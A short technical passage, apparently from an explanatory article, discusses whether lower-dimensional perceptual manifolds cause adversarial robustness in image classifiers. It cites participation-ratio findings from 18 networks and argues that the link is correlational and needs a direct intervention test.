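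Robustness does not generally require low-dimensional perceptual manifolds either. For data in a known 24-dimensional subspace, some classifier of the form g(Πx), where Π projects onto the subspace, has the lowest possible ℓ2 robust risk. This classifier ignores the other 3,048 directions, so its perceptual manifolds extend through all of them. Sampling these manifolds from noise would give a participation ratio of about 3,000, the same as for a fragile network.

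The relationship may still reflect something real in trained image networks. In the most robust network that Salvatore and colleagues illustrate, which had 71% robust accuracy, the lowest-dimensional classes had participation ratios between 80 and 140, and some samples from them looked like horses, dogs and deer. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, and its samples looked like noise. Even in robust networks, however, the main directions of variation matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

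None of the 18 networks was trained to lower the dimension of its perceptual manifolds. Adversarial training could reduce dimension and improve robustness separately, or lower dimension could result from robustness. To test whether lower dimension itself improves robustness, researchers would have to change the dimension directly, keep the training data and method otherwise the same, and measure robust accuracy.
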